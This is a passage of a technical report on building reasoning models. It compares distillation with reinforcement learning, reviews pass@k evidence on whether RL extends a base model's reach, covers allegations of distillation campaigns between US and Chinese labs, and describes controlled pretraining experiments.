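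1 − (1 − p)¹⁶

At p = 1%, about 15% of groups contain a correct solution. At p = 0.1%, fewer than 2% do, so nearly all the compute is wasted. Distillation gives the student a worked solution every time, and more to learn from in each one. A 6,000-token rollout gets one score in reinforcement learning, whereas a teacher's answer of that length provides 6,000 targets, one for each token. *Proposing Better Rollouts for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) likewise describes reinforcement learning as sparse feedback on outcomes and distillation as dense feedback on tokens.

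DeepSeek's other experiments fit this explanation. The early 7B and 16B models that had gained little from reinforcement learning began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Qwen2-Math-7B, which is specialized in mathematics, improved to 22.3% on AIME 2024 with reinforcement learning, but the distilled 7B student, built on that model's successor, reached 55.5%.

The 32B comparison tests only one reinforcement-learning recipe, and it leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Training R1-Zero and R1 took 142,000 GPU-hours, far more than training any of the students. A country that can download R1 doesn't have to repeat that training, but someone in the field has to train a teacher first. DeepSeek also concluded that further advances may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

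### How little data is enough

Within weeks, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), at Stanford and elsewhere, had cut the data to 1,000 examples. For *s1*, they collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write out its reasoning for each. They discarded questions that either of two Qwen models could already answer, then sampled across 50 subject areas, favouring problems with long reasoning. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the remaining 1,000 took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about 7 GPU-hours, which would cost about $14 at $2 per GPU-hour.

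The student's AIME 2024 score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. The team then changed how the model was run when answering. Whenever it tried to stop reasoning, the program blocked the stop and added the word "Wait", which often led the model to find its own mistake. This raised the score to 56.7%, close to the teacher's 60.0%. The test has only 30 problems, so the second gain amounts to two problems and the remaining gap to the teacher is one.

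The $14 excludes the cost of generating 59,000 answers with Gemini and selecting the 1,000 used for training. When the team chose 1,000 examples at random, or by length or variety alone, AIME scores fell by around 30% on average, while training on all 59,000 gave no substantial gain. Only 53.6% of the answers in the chosen set were correct. This suggests that the student already had most of the mathematics and learned a way of reasoning from the examples. DeepSeek's 32B student, trained on 800 times as much data, still scored 16 points higher.

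Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, found that a smaller student benefits from much more data. As their public training sets grew from about 17,000 examples to 114,000, 1 million and 1.2 million, the AIME 2024 scores of successive fine-tuned 7B Qwen models rose from 14.3% to 29.3%, 60.7% and 69.0%. The later sets also had better questions, so size doesn't explain the whole rise. The final model, OpenThinker3-7B, scored 53.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 38.0% for DeepSeek's 7B student in the same tests.

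Its reported 20.5-point lead on GPQA Diamond looks less certain, because Guha and colleagues measured DeepSeek's distilled model at 33.2%, whereas DeepSeek had reported 49.1%. Against DeepSeek's figure, the lead is 4.6 points.

The final training run was small. Even if the 1.2 million examples averaged 15,000 tokens and the student went through them five times, the run would need only about 2,600 H100-hours, or less than three hours on the yardstick cluster. Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments leading up to it, each with 31,600 examples. Together, these experiments used at least 26 times as many examples as the final dataset contains.

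They also found that filtering out wrong answers made no significant difference and that several answers to one question were a good substitute for more questions, which would save a newcomer money. QwQ-32B, a later version of Alibaba's reasoning model, was a better teacher than R1 despite scoring lower itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) suggests this is because a frontier model's reasoning can be too long and complex for a small student, which then learns more from a weaker teacher's shorter answers.

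### Having the teacher grade the student's own attempts

A student model that learns by copying always continues from the teacher's text during training, but in use it has to continue from its own, mistakes included. More data doesn't remove this weakness. *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* (2026) explains that the student has had no practice continuing from its own text, so its errors compound over a long answer.

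On-policy distillation, the subject of much of the 2026 research, addresses this by having the student write the answer and the teacher grade it token by token. At each position, the teacher reads what the student has written so far and gives its own probabilities for the next token. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) defines the loss on a rollout of N tokens as

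L = (1/N) × Σ D(teacher's probabilities, student's probabilities)

where D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. Suppose the student has just made an algebra mistake and gives a 90% chance to carrying on and 10% to going back, while the teacher gives 30% and 70%. With a common choice of D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the loss at that point is 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.9) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.1), or 1.03. It would be zero if the two agreed. The student thus learns to turn back after the kind of mistake it actually makes, and it gets this correction even when all its rollouts fail, which is where GRPO has nothing to offer.

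*Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that the teacher's grading reliably pushes failing rollouts toward success but becomes noisy when the student is already on a correct path. The compute is manageable, since a teacher of R1's size uses about 74 billion operations to grade each token, compared with 192 billion to train a 32B student on it. The student also has to generate its rollouts, which takes additional compute.

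Access to the teacher is a bigger constraint, because the standard form of the method needs the teacher's full probability distribution at every token. A developer can get this by running an open-weight model, but usually not by buying answers from a closed one. The teacher and student also need to split text into the same tokens, unless the developer finds a way to convert between the two tokenizations.

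*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) proposes a method that needs no stronger teacher. One copy of the model is given the correct solution to a problem and grades the attempts of another copy that works without it. This avoids depending on another developer's model, but it requires known solutions and a model capable enough to interpret them.

### What a student cannot get from its teacher

For a national programme, distillation is the cheapest way to a good reasoning model, but the teacher's quality limits the result. Both kinds of loss are lowest when the student's output matches the teacher's, so imitation does not train the student to surpass the teacher. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University trained a 72B Qwen model partly on about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. According to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, they warned that relying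 too heavily on distillation would leave developers dependent on breakthroughs by others.

A partial exception is when the developer trains the student only on the teacher's correct answers. Even if the teacher solves a problem only half the time, the training data then contains only correct solutions to it. In R1's own training, the Dev3 checkpoint learned from Dev2's correct answers and scored four points higher than Dev2 on AIME 2024. But this method requires known answers, and it can't produce a solution that the teacher never finds.

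Students also inherit the teacher's weaknesses. DeepSeek acknowledges that R1 is optimized for Chinese and English and may reason in English when a user writes in another language, which is a serious defect in a model meant for, say, Arabic speakers. R1 also couldn't use tools such as search engines. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), which tested models on multi-step work with software and other tools, found that DeepSeek's 7B student and OpenThinker3-7B scored below 3% on every test. A small model would struggle with such work anyway, but another 7B model trained specifically on software tasks reached about 15% on two of the tests.

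Reinforcement learning can further improve a distilled student. DeepSeek left this step to others but predicted substantial gains. Two teams then tried it on the 7B student, and Guha and colleagues found that its AIME 2025 score rose from 38.0% to 50.7% with the AceReason recipe and to 47.3% with Skywork. A country could therefore distill first, to make correct rollouts common enough for reinforcement learning to work with, and then apply reinforcement learning. Neither resulting model caught up with R1, however, and OpenThinker3-7B scored slightly higher than both on the same test without any reinforcement learning, by training on better distillation data.

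### Who may copy whom

The strongest teachers are closed models, and their makers restrict distillation from them. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's terms limit the use of its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and that Anthropic's terms forbid training competing systems without permission. Distillation is not illegal, although American officials argue that covertly collecting model output on a large scale can amount to theft of intellectual property.

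In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, as Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) reports. That is 20 times the number of examples in DeepSeek's set, though some of the exchanges may not have been used for training. OpenAI complained to Congress about similar conduct by DeepSeek the same month. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes that the American developers have themselves been accused of training on other people's work without permission.

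The US government made the same accusation in September in an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy. They claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. They also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 misleading because it omits the cost of distilled data.

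The agencies list GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the sources for R1 and V3, but all three came out after DeepSeek had released both models, so the agencies may have meant later updates.

China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies also use, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026). Moonshot has denied that K3's gains came from distillation and attributes them to changes in the model's architecture, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). In its published account, DeepSeek says it pretrained V3-Base only on web pages and e-books, with no deliberate use of synthetic data, but concedes that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The account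 doesn't say whether post-training used such answers.

Outsiders can't yet tell how much distillation contributed to the Chinese models. In July, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers saw a lack of evidence for the claims about K3. VOA reports that OpenAI has since linked part of an effort to extract its models' hidden reasoning to people associated with Moonshot. In the other direction, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) relays a report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data.

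A government elsewhere would be unwise to base a national programme on secretly copying a closed model. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has threatened Chinese firms with sanctions for such copying, and the September advisory recommends that American companies subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers, so the copied data might be corrupted without the buyer knowing.

Open teachers avoid most of this risk. DeepSeek released R1 under the permissive MIT licence, and the s1 team replaced Gemini's reasoning with R1's in its follow-up, s1.1, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). But if the American allegations are even partly right, the open teachers depend on closed ones. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that efforts to stop distillation would affect some Chinese laboratories sooner than limits on overseas computing would, because such efforts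 interfere with the post-training of intermediate releases. Countries that distil from those releases would then have weaker teachers too.

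## Does reinforcement learning add abilities the base model lacks?

Reinforcement learning made R1-Zero far more accurate at mathematics than its base model. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether it learned to solve problems the base couldn't, or only became more reliable on problems the base already solved occasionally. A country building on an open base model needs to know which, because in the second case the base limits which problems the model can solve, even with more reinforcement learning.

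### Measuring a model's reach with pass@k

Researchers usually study this question with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts at a problem is correct. Ordinary accuracy is pass@1. A model that solves a problem once in 50 attempts scores only 2% at pass@1, almost the same as a model that never solves it, but over 99% at pass@256. A large k therefore reveals solutions that a model can produce but rarely does.

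The simplest way to measure pass@k is to draw k answers and see whether any of them is right, but the result varies a good deal from one draw to the next. Researchers instead draw n answers, where n is at least k, count the number c that are correct, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of those choices that contain only wrong answers. Suppose a model gets 2 of 10 answers right and k is 5. Of the 252 ways to choose five answers, 56 contain only wrong ones, so the formula gives a pass@5 of 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Putting the observed success rate of 20% into 1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵ would give only 67%. That shortcut is too low on average, while the formula above is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions equals the true pass@k.

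A model can improve at k = 1 and get worse at k = 64. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 10% of the time, and after training it solves eight of them 95% of the time and never solves the other two.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 76% |
| 4 | 34% | 80% |
| 16 | 81% | 80% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 80% |

Training has raised ordinary accuracy more than sevenfold, and almost any user would prefer the trained model. But the trained model no longer solves two problems that the base model could, so the base model overtakes it when each gets 16 attempts per problem.

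### Why a problem nobody solves teaches nothing

GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every rollout in the group fails. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, prove this and work out how often a problem is useful. If the model solves it with probability p on each attempt, a group of G rollouts contains both successes and failures with probability

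1 − (1 − p)ᴳ − pᴳ

This is highest at p = 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%, since a problem the model always solves gives GRPO no contrast either.

Cost partly limits what reinforcement learning can teach a model about problems it rarely solves. At R1-Zero's cost of about four cents a rollout, a single success costs around $40 if the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, and $4,000 if it succeeds once in 100,000. The model needs many successes on many problems.

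The proof covers only the reward from the problem itself. Training on easier problems changes parameters that the model also uses on hard ones, and this can raise the success rate on a hard problem above zero. How often this happens has to be measured by experiment.

### When the base model overtakes the trained one

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the best-known case that reinforcement learning adds no new abilities. They compared open models with versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning. In mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 at 7B, 14B and 32B and Llama 3.1 at 8B, allowing up to 128 attempts per problem on the larger tests and up to 1,024 on AIME 2024.

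The trained models solved more problems than their base models at small k, but fewer at large k. On the Minerva test, the 32B base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. Two models that their developers had trained to do well on AIME began nearly 30 points ahead of their base models, but the base models overtook them too as k grew. Results in programming and in mathematics with diagrams followed the same pattern.

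Yue and colleagues also checked which problems each model could solve. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had solved. Of about 50 consecutive programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the base model had not.

They then trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics, and held back 821 for testing. All figures are percentages.

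| Model | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| After 150 steps | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| After 300 steps | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| After 450 steps | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

In the first 150 steps, accuracy on new problems more than doubled, while pass@256 fell by less than a point. Most of the drop in pass@256 came later, when accuracy rose by another 16 points on the training problems but only three on new ones. That looks like overtraining on a small set. With 128 problems per step, the run went through its 2,000 problems about 29 times, whereas R1-Zero's run went through roughly 80,000 questions about four times.

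A comparison of six training algorithms gave a similar result. On the new problems, three of the trained models scored slightly above the base model at pass@256 and three scored slightly below. This part of the evidence supports the claim that ordinary reinforcement learning leaves the range of problems a model can solve about the same, and gives weaker support to the claim that it narrows that range.

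Yue and colleagues think that pretraining both helps and confines the model. There are so many possible texts that reinforcement learning could hardly begin without a pretrained model to produce sensible ones. But the model then samples mostly what pretraining made likely, and its rare departures are usually nonsense that earns no reward. Training with 32 rollouts per problem instead of 8 let the model solve somewhat more problems when given many attempts, but the base model still solved more. Raising the randomness of the trained model's output to match the base's didn't close the gap either. Learning from a teacher model did help. The share of problems solved by DeepSeek's distilled 7B model stayed well above that of its own base at every number of attempts they tested.

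### Lucky guesses

A large k gives a model many chances to guess. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would have a 64% chance of guessing the right one within 1,024 tries.

Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those with an accuracy below 5%. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model correctly answered 25 such problems and had at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The trained model also answered 25 correctly and had a valid solution for 23. For AIME 2024, they first removed 12 of the 30 problems because the answers were too easy to guess. Among the hardest of the rest, the base model had valid solutions to five problems, with one more unclear, and the trained model had valid solutions to four. This difference is too small to show that the base model can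 solve more AIME problems, but the results suggest that training added little to the range of problems the model could solve.

Whether a base model's reasoning counts as "valid" is also a matter of judgement. One of the two base-model answers that the paper prints as correct reaches the right total, 73, despite two addition errors. The model writes 1,924 instead of 2,024 and 805 instead of 905, and the errors cancel. Its equation was right, so the answer wasn't a blind guess, but the working would not earn full marks.

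Programming is a better test, because a wrong program very rarely passes every unit test by luck. The base models overtook the RL-trained models there too, so guessing can't explain the whole pattern.

### How much of the gain is formatting

Some of what reinforcement learning adds in a short run isn't reasoning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines 13 checkpoints from a GRPO run on a 1.5B Qwen model. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features that people can often interpret. Using the same autoencoder for every checkpoint made it possible to follow each feature through training.

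Only about ten features changed substantially. Those that grew stronger mostly marked arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and mathematical formatting. When Du and colleagues artificially strengthened these features in the base model, its score rose about as much as it had with reinforcement learning.

That score counted an answer only if the model put it inside the required tags, and training raised it from 5.0% to 17.5%. When the team ignored the tags and checked only the answer, accuracy went from 27.5% to 30.8%, which is within the margin of error. Training for another 2,000 steps improved reasoning more, raising accuracy on this second measure from 30.0% to 40.8%.

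The same study tested whether the base model could already solve the problems gained in training. It found 29 GSM8K problems that the base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, got wrong on its single most likely answer and the trained model got right, then sampled the base model 64 times on each. The base model solved 91% of them within 16 attempts and all 29 within 64. This is good evidence about the typical gain from a short training run, but little evidence about hard problems. The base model already solved these 29 in almost a quarter of its attempts, so none of them was near the limit of its ability.

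On easy problems, prompting can improve accuracy almost as much as reinforcement learning. Showing the base model a few worked examples raised its GSM8K accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, compared with 76.0% after reinforcement learning. On the harder MATH-500, the examples raised accuracy from 36.0% to only 45.2%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 61.4%. A team should therefore try prompting before paying for training, and measure any gain from training against a well-prompted base model.

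### Problems the base failed 1,024 times

Many of the usual tests leave little room to detect new abilities. Qwen2.5-7B already solves 96.2% of MATH-500 within 256 attempts, so training could add at most 3.8 points. *MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark designed to avoid this problem.

They began with 53,682 problems and kept those that had whole-number answers and passed other quality checks. They dropped any problem that DeepSeek's distilled 7B model solved within 16 attempts, took a random sample of the rest, and kept only problems whose listed answer OpenAI's o4-mini-high or GPT-5-Mini could reproduce. They then drew 1,024 answers to each remaining problem from each of 21 open models with up to 8B parameters. This left 181 problems that at least one model had failed, and each base model is tested on the ones it failed. The work took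 over 20,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100s, an older chip than the H100.

The problems cover ordinary secondary-school topics, and their median difficulty for people, as rated by GPT-5, is 4 out of 10.

The last column below gives the share of previously unsolved problems that each trained model solved within 1,024 attempts.

| Starting model | Trained model | Method | Problems the starting model failed | Solved after training |
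|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's 1.5B student | DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek's 1.5B student | Nemotron, version 1 | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek's 1.5B student | Nemotron, version 2 | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 9.6% |
| DeepSeek's 7B student | Skywork-OR1 | Reinforcement learning | 99 | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-4B | Distillation | 112 | 58.9% |
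| Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-8B | Distillation | 116 | 66.4% |

The two Nemotron models come from ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), an Nvidia project that researchers often cite as evidence that reinforcement learning can extend a model's reach if it runs long enough. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that ProRL's gains in reach came on tasks where the base model did poorly, specifically two-dimensional puzzles made of letters. On MATH-Beyond its gains were small, and version 2, which was trained for longer, solved only two more problems out of 115. Both results could be right, since pretraining data contains a great deal of contest mathematics and probably few letter puzzles, so reinforcement learning has more room to improve performance on the puzzles.

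Chance may account for some of the smaller gains. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 36% chance of failing 1,024 times in a row. Without any training, it would then have a 64% chance of solving that problem at least once in another 1,024 attempts. Mayilvahanan and colleagues treat the base model's score as zero and don't subtract the problems it would solve in a second set of attempts. This matters for a gain of 5 or 10%, less for Skywork's 21%, and hardly at all for the distilled models.

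Skywork-OR1's developers took steps to keep the model's output varied during training, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues suspect this is why it did better. But it also started from a larger model, so the table can't be used to separate the two causes. The comparison with distillation is also inexact because the Qwen3 models had different bases and training. Still, problems that a model failed more than 1,000 times were clearly not too hard for a model of its size to learn. Reinforcement learning lacked a way to find the solutions, which a teacher model supplied in distillation.

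### From no solutions to full success

Sun and colleagues produced the clearest case of reinforcement learning extending a model beyond its measured abilities. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry, and invented a small programming language for it. Since the language was new, no model could have seen solutions in pretraining. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept a tape only if it contains a given sequence of colours.

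The experiment started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already post-trained, and used 742 puzzles for training and 100 for testing. The starting model solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts each, or at least 12,800 attempts in total, which puts its average success rate below roughly 1 in 4,000.

Ordinary GRPO got nowhere, as the argument about failed groups predicts. The researchers got past this in two steps:

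1. They gave partial credit, scoring each program by the share of test cases it passed. The model improved for about 100 steps and then stalled, with fewer than 1 in 10,000 programs passing every test.
2. They switched back to rewarding only fully correct programs. For about 450 steps, the success rate stayed under 1%. Then it rose suddenly to nearly 100%, and the trained model solved the whole test set.

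Researchers call this late jump "grokking". The second phase used about 350,000 rollouts before the jump, at 768 rollouts per step. A team that stopped at step 400 would have concluded that the method had failed. Yue and colleagues' run ended at step 450, so it doesn't rule out a late jump, although it gave no partial credit that could have started one and its pass@256 was falling.

This result shows that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base, at least in the sense of solving problems the base model failed to solve in a large number of attempts. It is harder to say whether the ability was new in a deeper sense. Sun and colleagues note that the puzzles resemble finite-state automata, a standard topic in computer science, so the model may have assembled a new method from familiar parts. Only experiments that control what a model saw in pretraining can settle that.

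The method also has practical limits. Sun and colleagues report that trained models could handle harder versions of familiar tasks and combine skills they had learned separately, but mostly failed when a task needed a different kind of solution. Partial credit is also harder to give in mathematics, where a person or a program has to grade the intermediate steps, than in programming, where test cases supply it.

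### A little help from a teacher

Cai and colleagues combined reinforcement learning with a small amount of distillation. They trained five models with 7B or 8B parameters in three rounds. In each round, they sampled every training problem up to 256 times to find the ones at the edge of the model's ability. A teacher model then wrote solutions to 20 to 43 of these problems, and the researchers fine-tuned the student model on those solutions before continuing with GRPO. Over the three rounds, no student received more than about 100 teacher solutions.

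Averaged over the five models and three tests (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500), pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than for the base models. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it was half a point lower than for the base models, much as Yue and colleagues had found. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 problems that their base models had failed, but failed 38 that the base models had solved.

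If these gains hold up, a team could use a few dozen well-chosen solutions to help a model solve more problems, where DeepSeek's distillation used 800,000. But Cai and colleagues didn't test a model that had the teacher's solutions but no reinforcement learning, so it's unclear how much each contributed. Their tables also give two different figures for some results, such as 63.9% and 46.1% for one trained model's pass@1 on MATH-500.

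Some of the starting scores also look wrong. An 8B student distilled from a later version of R1 reportedly solved no AIME 2024 problems on the first attempt and only 16.7% within 256 attempts, whereas DeepSeek's first 7B student had scored 55.5% on the first attempt. The test set-up probably lowered the 8B model's scores, perhaps by cutting off long answers. If it did cut them off, some of the solutions that appear new after reinforcement learning may be ones the model could already find, but not within the length limit.

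### What a national team should take from the dispute

Most users need one good answer. Someone who asks a model to check a contract or explain a tax rule can't automatically pick the right response out of 64, and taking the most common answer won't help if the model is right only 10% of the time and usually makes the same mistake. Even where an automatic check exists, repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. In the ten-problem example, the base model would need ten attempts on average to solve a problem, while the trained model would need about one on the eight it can solve. A team that serves the public from 1,000 chips would need that extra compute on every request.

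Such a team also has a lot of room to improve a model before reaching the limits of its base. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, the 7B base could solve 69.1% of new olympiad problems within 256 attempts, but none of the six algorithms raised accuracy on a single attempt above 30%. Closing even half of that gap would be a large improvement, without giving the model any ability its base lacked.

The ceiling set by the base model matters more for the strategic claim that a country can come close to the frontier and stay there. The best closed models solve problems that a weaker base model may never solve in any practical number of attempts. To solve those problems, a team must design rewards for partial progress on each kind of task, obtain solutions from a stronger model, or wait for a better base model. The first option takes expertise, and the other two depend on other developers.

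It also matters for Thomson Reuters' proposal that each generation of a model can start from the last until the original base makes little difference. Yue and colleagues' longest run lowered pass@256 by five points, and a team that repeated such runs without adding new material might end up with a reliable model that had little left to learn from its own attempts. The team could watch for this by measuring pass@k before each round. Sampling 1,000 problems 256 times each would cost about $10,000 at R1-Zero's price per rollout, and much less on a smaller model.

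All of this evidence comes from models of 32B or smaller, and most of it from models under 10B. Reinforcement learning helped DeepSeek's larger models more than its small ones, so these findings may not hold at V3's size. DeepSeek reports R1-Zero's scores for single attempts and majority votes, which don't show what V3-Base could have solved in 256 tries. Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, has since measured best-of-K results while training its much larger Composer 2. Until there is more evidence at that scale, a national team would be safest to assume that reinforcement learning will make its model more reliable at what the base can do, and to choose a base that already has the abilities it needs.

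## What the base model must already contain

To choose a base model with the right abilities, a team must know which abilities reinforcement learning builds on. Released models are poor evidence for this because their makers rarely publish the pretraining data, and a skill that appears after reinforcement learning may already have been in the base. Several researchers have therefore pretrained small models on artificial problems, so that they know everything each model has seen.

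### Training at the edge of the base's ability

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, used a program that writes arithmetic word problems of any chosen length and can set the same calculation in a story about zoo animals, schools or film festivals. They pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. In every test, they counted an attempt as correct only if every step and the final answer were right, which rules out lucky guesses.

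Within 128 attempts, the base model solved nearly all problems with 2 to 10 operations, some with 11 to 14, and almost none with 15 to 20. Zhang and colleagues then ran GRPO on this base model in separate runs, each using about 200,000 samples from one of four ranges: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations.

Training on any of the ranges raised pass@1 on problems with 2 to 10 operations but never raised pass@128, so the model only became more reliable at what it could already do. Training on 11–14 operations raised pass@128 on both groups of longer problems, by up to 42 points, and the model could now solve problems longer than any it had trained on. When training used 7–10 or 17–20 operations, the reward soon levelled off. The model had little left to learn from the 7–10 range, and nearly every rollout failed on the 17–20 range.

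This fits the pattern in the dispute over pass@k, where reinforcement learning expanded what a model could solve mainly on tasks that are rare in pretraining data. In practice, a team can apply this by training on problems that the model usually fails but sometimes solves, and repeating the selection as the model improves.

However, the gain took a lot of compute relative to the base. Zhang and colleagues' formula equates 200,000 samples with pretraining on 4.2 billion tokens, assuming that every rollout runs to the maximum length. That is 42% of the compute used to train the base, compared with about 5% for R1.

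### How much exposure a new subject needs

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues pretrained models on zoo stories of every length, plus a small share of the simplest school stories, which have two operations. They then ran reinforcement learning on equal amounts of both kinds, at all lengths. When school stories made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the models failed to apply their arithmetic to longer school stories. At 1%, the models succeeded even on school stories with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points.

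In a further run, school stories made up only 0.1% of pretraining but covered every length from 2 to 20 operations. The model then transferred much of its skill to them even when reinforcement learning included no school stories. Variety can apparently make up for quantity, so the 1% figure isn't a general threshold. Zoo and school stories also use the same English and arithmetic, so they differ much less than English and Welsh do, or mathematics and tax law. The experiments support only the weaker conclusion that a base model with a little exposure to a subject can respond far better to reinforcement learning than one with none.

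The base model that gains most from reinforcement learning isn't necessarily the best one to choose. When Zhang and colleagues put more of the harder problems into pretraining, the model ended up better after reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning contributed less. It added the most, more than 22 points on the longest problems, when 20% of the pretraining problems had 8 to 10 operations. A developer who advertises a large gain may therefore have started from a weaker base.

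Zhang and colleagues also tested mid-training, their name for continued pretraining on data chosen to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. They split a fixed amount of compute in different proportions between next-token prediction and GRPO, both on problems with 11 to 14 operations. Single-attempt accuracy on problems of that length was highest when GRPO got 20% of the compute, and accuracy on longer problems was highest when it got 80%. On the longer problems, the combination beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%.

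The advantage depended partly on the compute budget. At the equivalent of 4.2 billion training tokens, the 80% split also had the highest pass@128 on the longest problems, but at 8.4 billion or more, reinforcement learning alone did best on that measure. A team with little compute therefore has more reason to prepare its base model before reinforcement learning.

### Making shortcuts out of familiar steps

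In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) looked more closely at what a model builds from the steps it already knows. They invented a string-rewriting game with a 20-letter alphabet, in which each letter can expand into one to three longer strings. If b expands to dff, for example, then dff can contract to b. They pretrained a small model on random chains of such moves, then used GRPO to train it to contract a long string to a single target letter.

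The model had to write out its moves within 256 tokens. The ordinary solution fitted within that limit on the easiest of five levels. Each harder level added one step, so the model needed a shortcut from the second level upward. The team tested the model on 16 problems per level.

| Level | Solved by the base within 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 16 |
| 2 | 3 of 16 |
| 3 | 1 of 16 |
| 4 | 0 of 16 |
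| 5 | 0 of 16 |

After GRPO on problems from the first three levels, the model could solve problems from the top two within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine moves. For example, if ae contracts to c and bc contracts to a, then bae becomes bc and then a. The trained model wrote this as one move, "bae to a". Pretraining had never included such a move, but the grammar allows it. The reward checked only the format and the final letter, so the model could also have earned it with invalid moves.

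Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, in which a model trains only on its own successful attempts. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first, then stalled, and the model kept making many invalid moves. It had copied everything in the successful attempts, including moves that contributed nothing. GRPO also trains on failed attempts, so a bad move that is common in them becomes less likely even if it sometimes occurs in a successful one.

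The result depended on how the pretraining data arranged the basic moves. Models that had often seen several contractions in a row later learned many shortcuts. Another model, pretrained on data with about as many contractions but fewer consecutive ones, learned far fewer shortcuts. The base model therefore needed to have seen sequences of steps leading to a simpler result, as well as individual steps.

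They repeated the main test on Qwen3-4B with logic circuits, after fine-tuning it on single simplification steps. On the four levels where the ordinary solution was too long, the fine-tuned model rarely succeeded even within 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits within 16 attempts. It also applied a type of shortcut that training had never required, and did so correctly on seven of nine circuits.

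These are some of the clearest examples of reinforcement learning going beyond a base model, but the token limit makes the base model look weaker than it was. The harder problems used the same rules as the easy ones, and the base model might have solved some of them with a higher limit. GRPO taught it to do familiar work in fewer steps, which is useful but doesn't supply knowledge it lacked.

### Skills without a complete solution

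Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, proposes two measurements to make before post-training. One is whether the base ever produces a complete correct solution within a feasible number of attempts, which Qu calls full-solution support. The other is primitive coverage, meaning whether the base can carry out each step of the solution when told which step to do. Together they lead to three predictions:

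- If a base has both, reinforcement learning should make it more reliable.
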